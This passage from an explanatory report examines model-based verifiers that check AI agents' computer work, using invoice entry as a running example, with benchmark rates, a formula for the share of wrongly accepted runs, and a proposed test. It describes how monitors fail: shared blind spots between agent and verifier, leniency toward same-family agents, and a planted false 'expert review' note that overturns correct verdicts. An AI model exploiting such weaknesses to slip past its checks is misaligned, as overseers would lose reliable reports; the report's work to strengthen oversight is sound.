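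A verifier that reads business systems needs its own access rights. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA had root access (unrestricted control of the test phone), but its software limited it to a fixed list of read-only checks. With rented accounting software, the company could create a read-only account that can open invoices but not payroll, and obtain a second login for the portal. If the verifier used the employee's session, it would have the same permissions as the agent it was checking.

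Where both systems can export every field, comparing them row by row is cheaper and more exact than using a second model. A second model is most useful for checking scans and finding errors that depend on meaning. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each agent's finished spreadsheet against a correct solution. The model agreed with 92 per cent of 408 expert judgements. It also caught a formula that covered the wrong four quarters but happened to produce the expected number.

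### Runs that look right but answer another request

Obvious failures are easy to reject, so a verifier's score depends on how subtle the failures are. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately subtle ones. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of slightly different instructions, and the researchers swapped the recordings within each pair. Each recording therefore shows competent work on the wrong request, much like an invoice entered neatly under a similarly named supplier.

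The 528 hardest cases were selected because three other models found them difficult. On these, the best judge, GPT-5.5, rejected 90.0 per cent of the wrong recordings but accepted only 71.8 per cent of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was more balanced, rejecting 75.4 per cent of the wrong recordings and accepting 76.7 per cent of the right ones. On the easier cases, both judges averaged more than 92 per cent.

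Tools that let a judge search the recording helped some models and hurt others. All the main judges had the most trouble identifying harmful side effects. In one case, the person completed the requested project update but also posted it to an all-staff channel, and Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run. A verifier could similarly approve 400 correct invoices and overlook a changed bank account.

### Shared blind spots

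A verifier that uses the same model as the agent may misread a blurred digit the same way the agent did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. The models a company would most like to use as verifiers may therefore share the most errors with its agent.

Adding verifiers helps less than one would expect from their number, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). When several models consistently make the same error, their answers show no disagreement to investigate.

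It isn't clear that using a verifier from another company prevents lenient judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards a Claude agent's failures, and GPT-6 Sol was more lenient towards GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 mini was harder on GPT-4o, although OpenAI makes both. With only two agents, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of a shared developer from differences in ability.

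Giving a verifier different evidence may matter more than using a different model. When Sun and colleagues combined several VeriCUA passes on AndroidWorld, replacing a repeat of the same checks with a visual pass raised agreement with the benchmark from 80.9 to 84.3 per cent. Their online tests used the same Gemini model for the agent and the verifier, so the false-acceptance rates already reflect some errors that the two share. The Universal Verifier's test was easier in this respect because a much stronger model judged a small agent.

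A verifier can also find the right evidence and then disregard it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges access to files, databases and other tools, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had reached a new database but still failed the run because the note said the expert had failed it.

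In most of the overturned verdicts from two Claude judges, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. An instruction not to trust earlier reviews cut the rate for one of them from 18 to 5 per cent, but also made that judge less likely to accept a helpful correction. An accounts department should therefore not tell the verifier that the employee has already checked the batch, or pass on the agent's claim that every invoice is correct.

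### How many accepted runs are wrong

A false-acceptance rate of 14 per cent doesn't mean that 14 per cent of accepted runs are wrong. It describes only the runs that failed. The share of accepted runs that are wrong also depends on how often the agent succeeds:

wrong share = (1 − *s*) × *f* / [(1 − *s*) × *f* + *s* × *a*]

Here *s* is the agent's success rate, *f* is the false-acceptance rate and *a* is the share of good runs that the verifier accepts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs and the verifier accepts all 900. With a false-acceptance rate of 14 per cent, it also accepts 14 of the 100 failures. Of the 914 accepted runs, 14 are then failures, or about 1.5 per cent.

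Real verifiers reject some good runs. The next table applies their published rates to an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The table is not a ranking of the verifiers, because the tests differ in difficulty.

| Verifier and test | False acceptance | Good runs accepted | Accepted runs that are wrong | Runs left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, 140 runs | 1% | 68% | 0.2% | 39% |
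| Universal Verifier, 106 runs | 8% | 69% | 1.3% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, hardest swapped recordings | 10% | 71.8% | 1.5% | 34% |
| VeriCUA, OSWorld | 13.9% | 71.3% | 2.1% | 34% |
| Final-screenshot judge, OSWorld | 27.9% | 75.0% | 4.0% | 30% |

Even the weakest of these verifiers looks good by this measure, mainly because 90 per cent of the runs were right before any check. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that a person has to review about a third of all runs, most of them correct.

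The verifier should judge each invoice as a separate run. At the error rate assumed earlier, only 0.8 per cent of 400-invoice batches contain no errors. If the verifier instead gave one verdict on each batch and wrongly accepted 14 per cent of the faulty ones, about 95 per cent of the batches it accepted would contain at least one error.

If five of 400 invoices were wrong and the verifier matched VeriCUA's OSWorld rates, it would leave about 118 invoices for the employee to check, which would take 39 minutes. Those 118 would include about four of the five wrong ones. An average of 0.7 wrong invoices per batch would remain among those the verifier accepted. The employee would save more than an hour and a half compared with checking everything, and would find an error in roughly one invoice in 27 instead of one in 80, which might make it easier to stay attentive.

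The verifier also takes computing time. The Universal Verifier needed 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots. With five screenshots per invoice, it could need up to 18 calls per invoice, or 7,200 for the batch. The department could reduce this by reusing criteria across invoices.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges for transaction agents in live use, recommends using a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality of the agent's work. For the invoice job, a report of "no errors found" should therefore come with an estimate of how many errors the verifier probably missed.

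### A test on the agent's own errors

The published rates come from benchmark tasks, and none shows how often a verifier would accept a wrong invoice. Researchers could measure this by adding verifiers to the trial proposed earlier, in which an agent enters already checked invoices in a test system. Several verifiers would judge each entry, some from screenshots alone and others with read-only access to both systems. Some would use the same model as the agent and others a different one.

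A test of the second model, the verifier, would have to include errors that the agent made itself. Planted errors are useful for testing rare problems, such as a changed bank account, but they can't reveal a blind spot that the two models share. If a researcher changes 1,284.50 to 1,234.50 on a clear invoice, the verifier will probably notice. If the agent types 1,234.50 because the scan is hard to read, the verifier may misread the scan the same way and miss the error.

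The researchers would need about 185 wrong invoices to measure a false-acceptance rate of around 14 per cent to within five percentage points. At five wrong invoices per batch, that is 37 batches, or fewer if a larger share of the invoices were difficult. The researchers would also record how many good invoices each verifier rejected, how often it abstained and how long a person took to settle the remaining cases.

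The most informative comparison would be between how often a verifier catches planted errors and how often it catches the agent's own. If it caught nearly all of both, the department could reasonably let it decide which invoices a person needs to see. If it missed many of the agent's own errors, someone would still have to read the difficult scans, even if the verifier caught the planted errors and scored well on the benchmarks.
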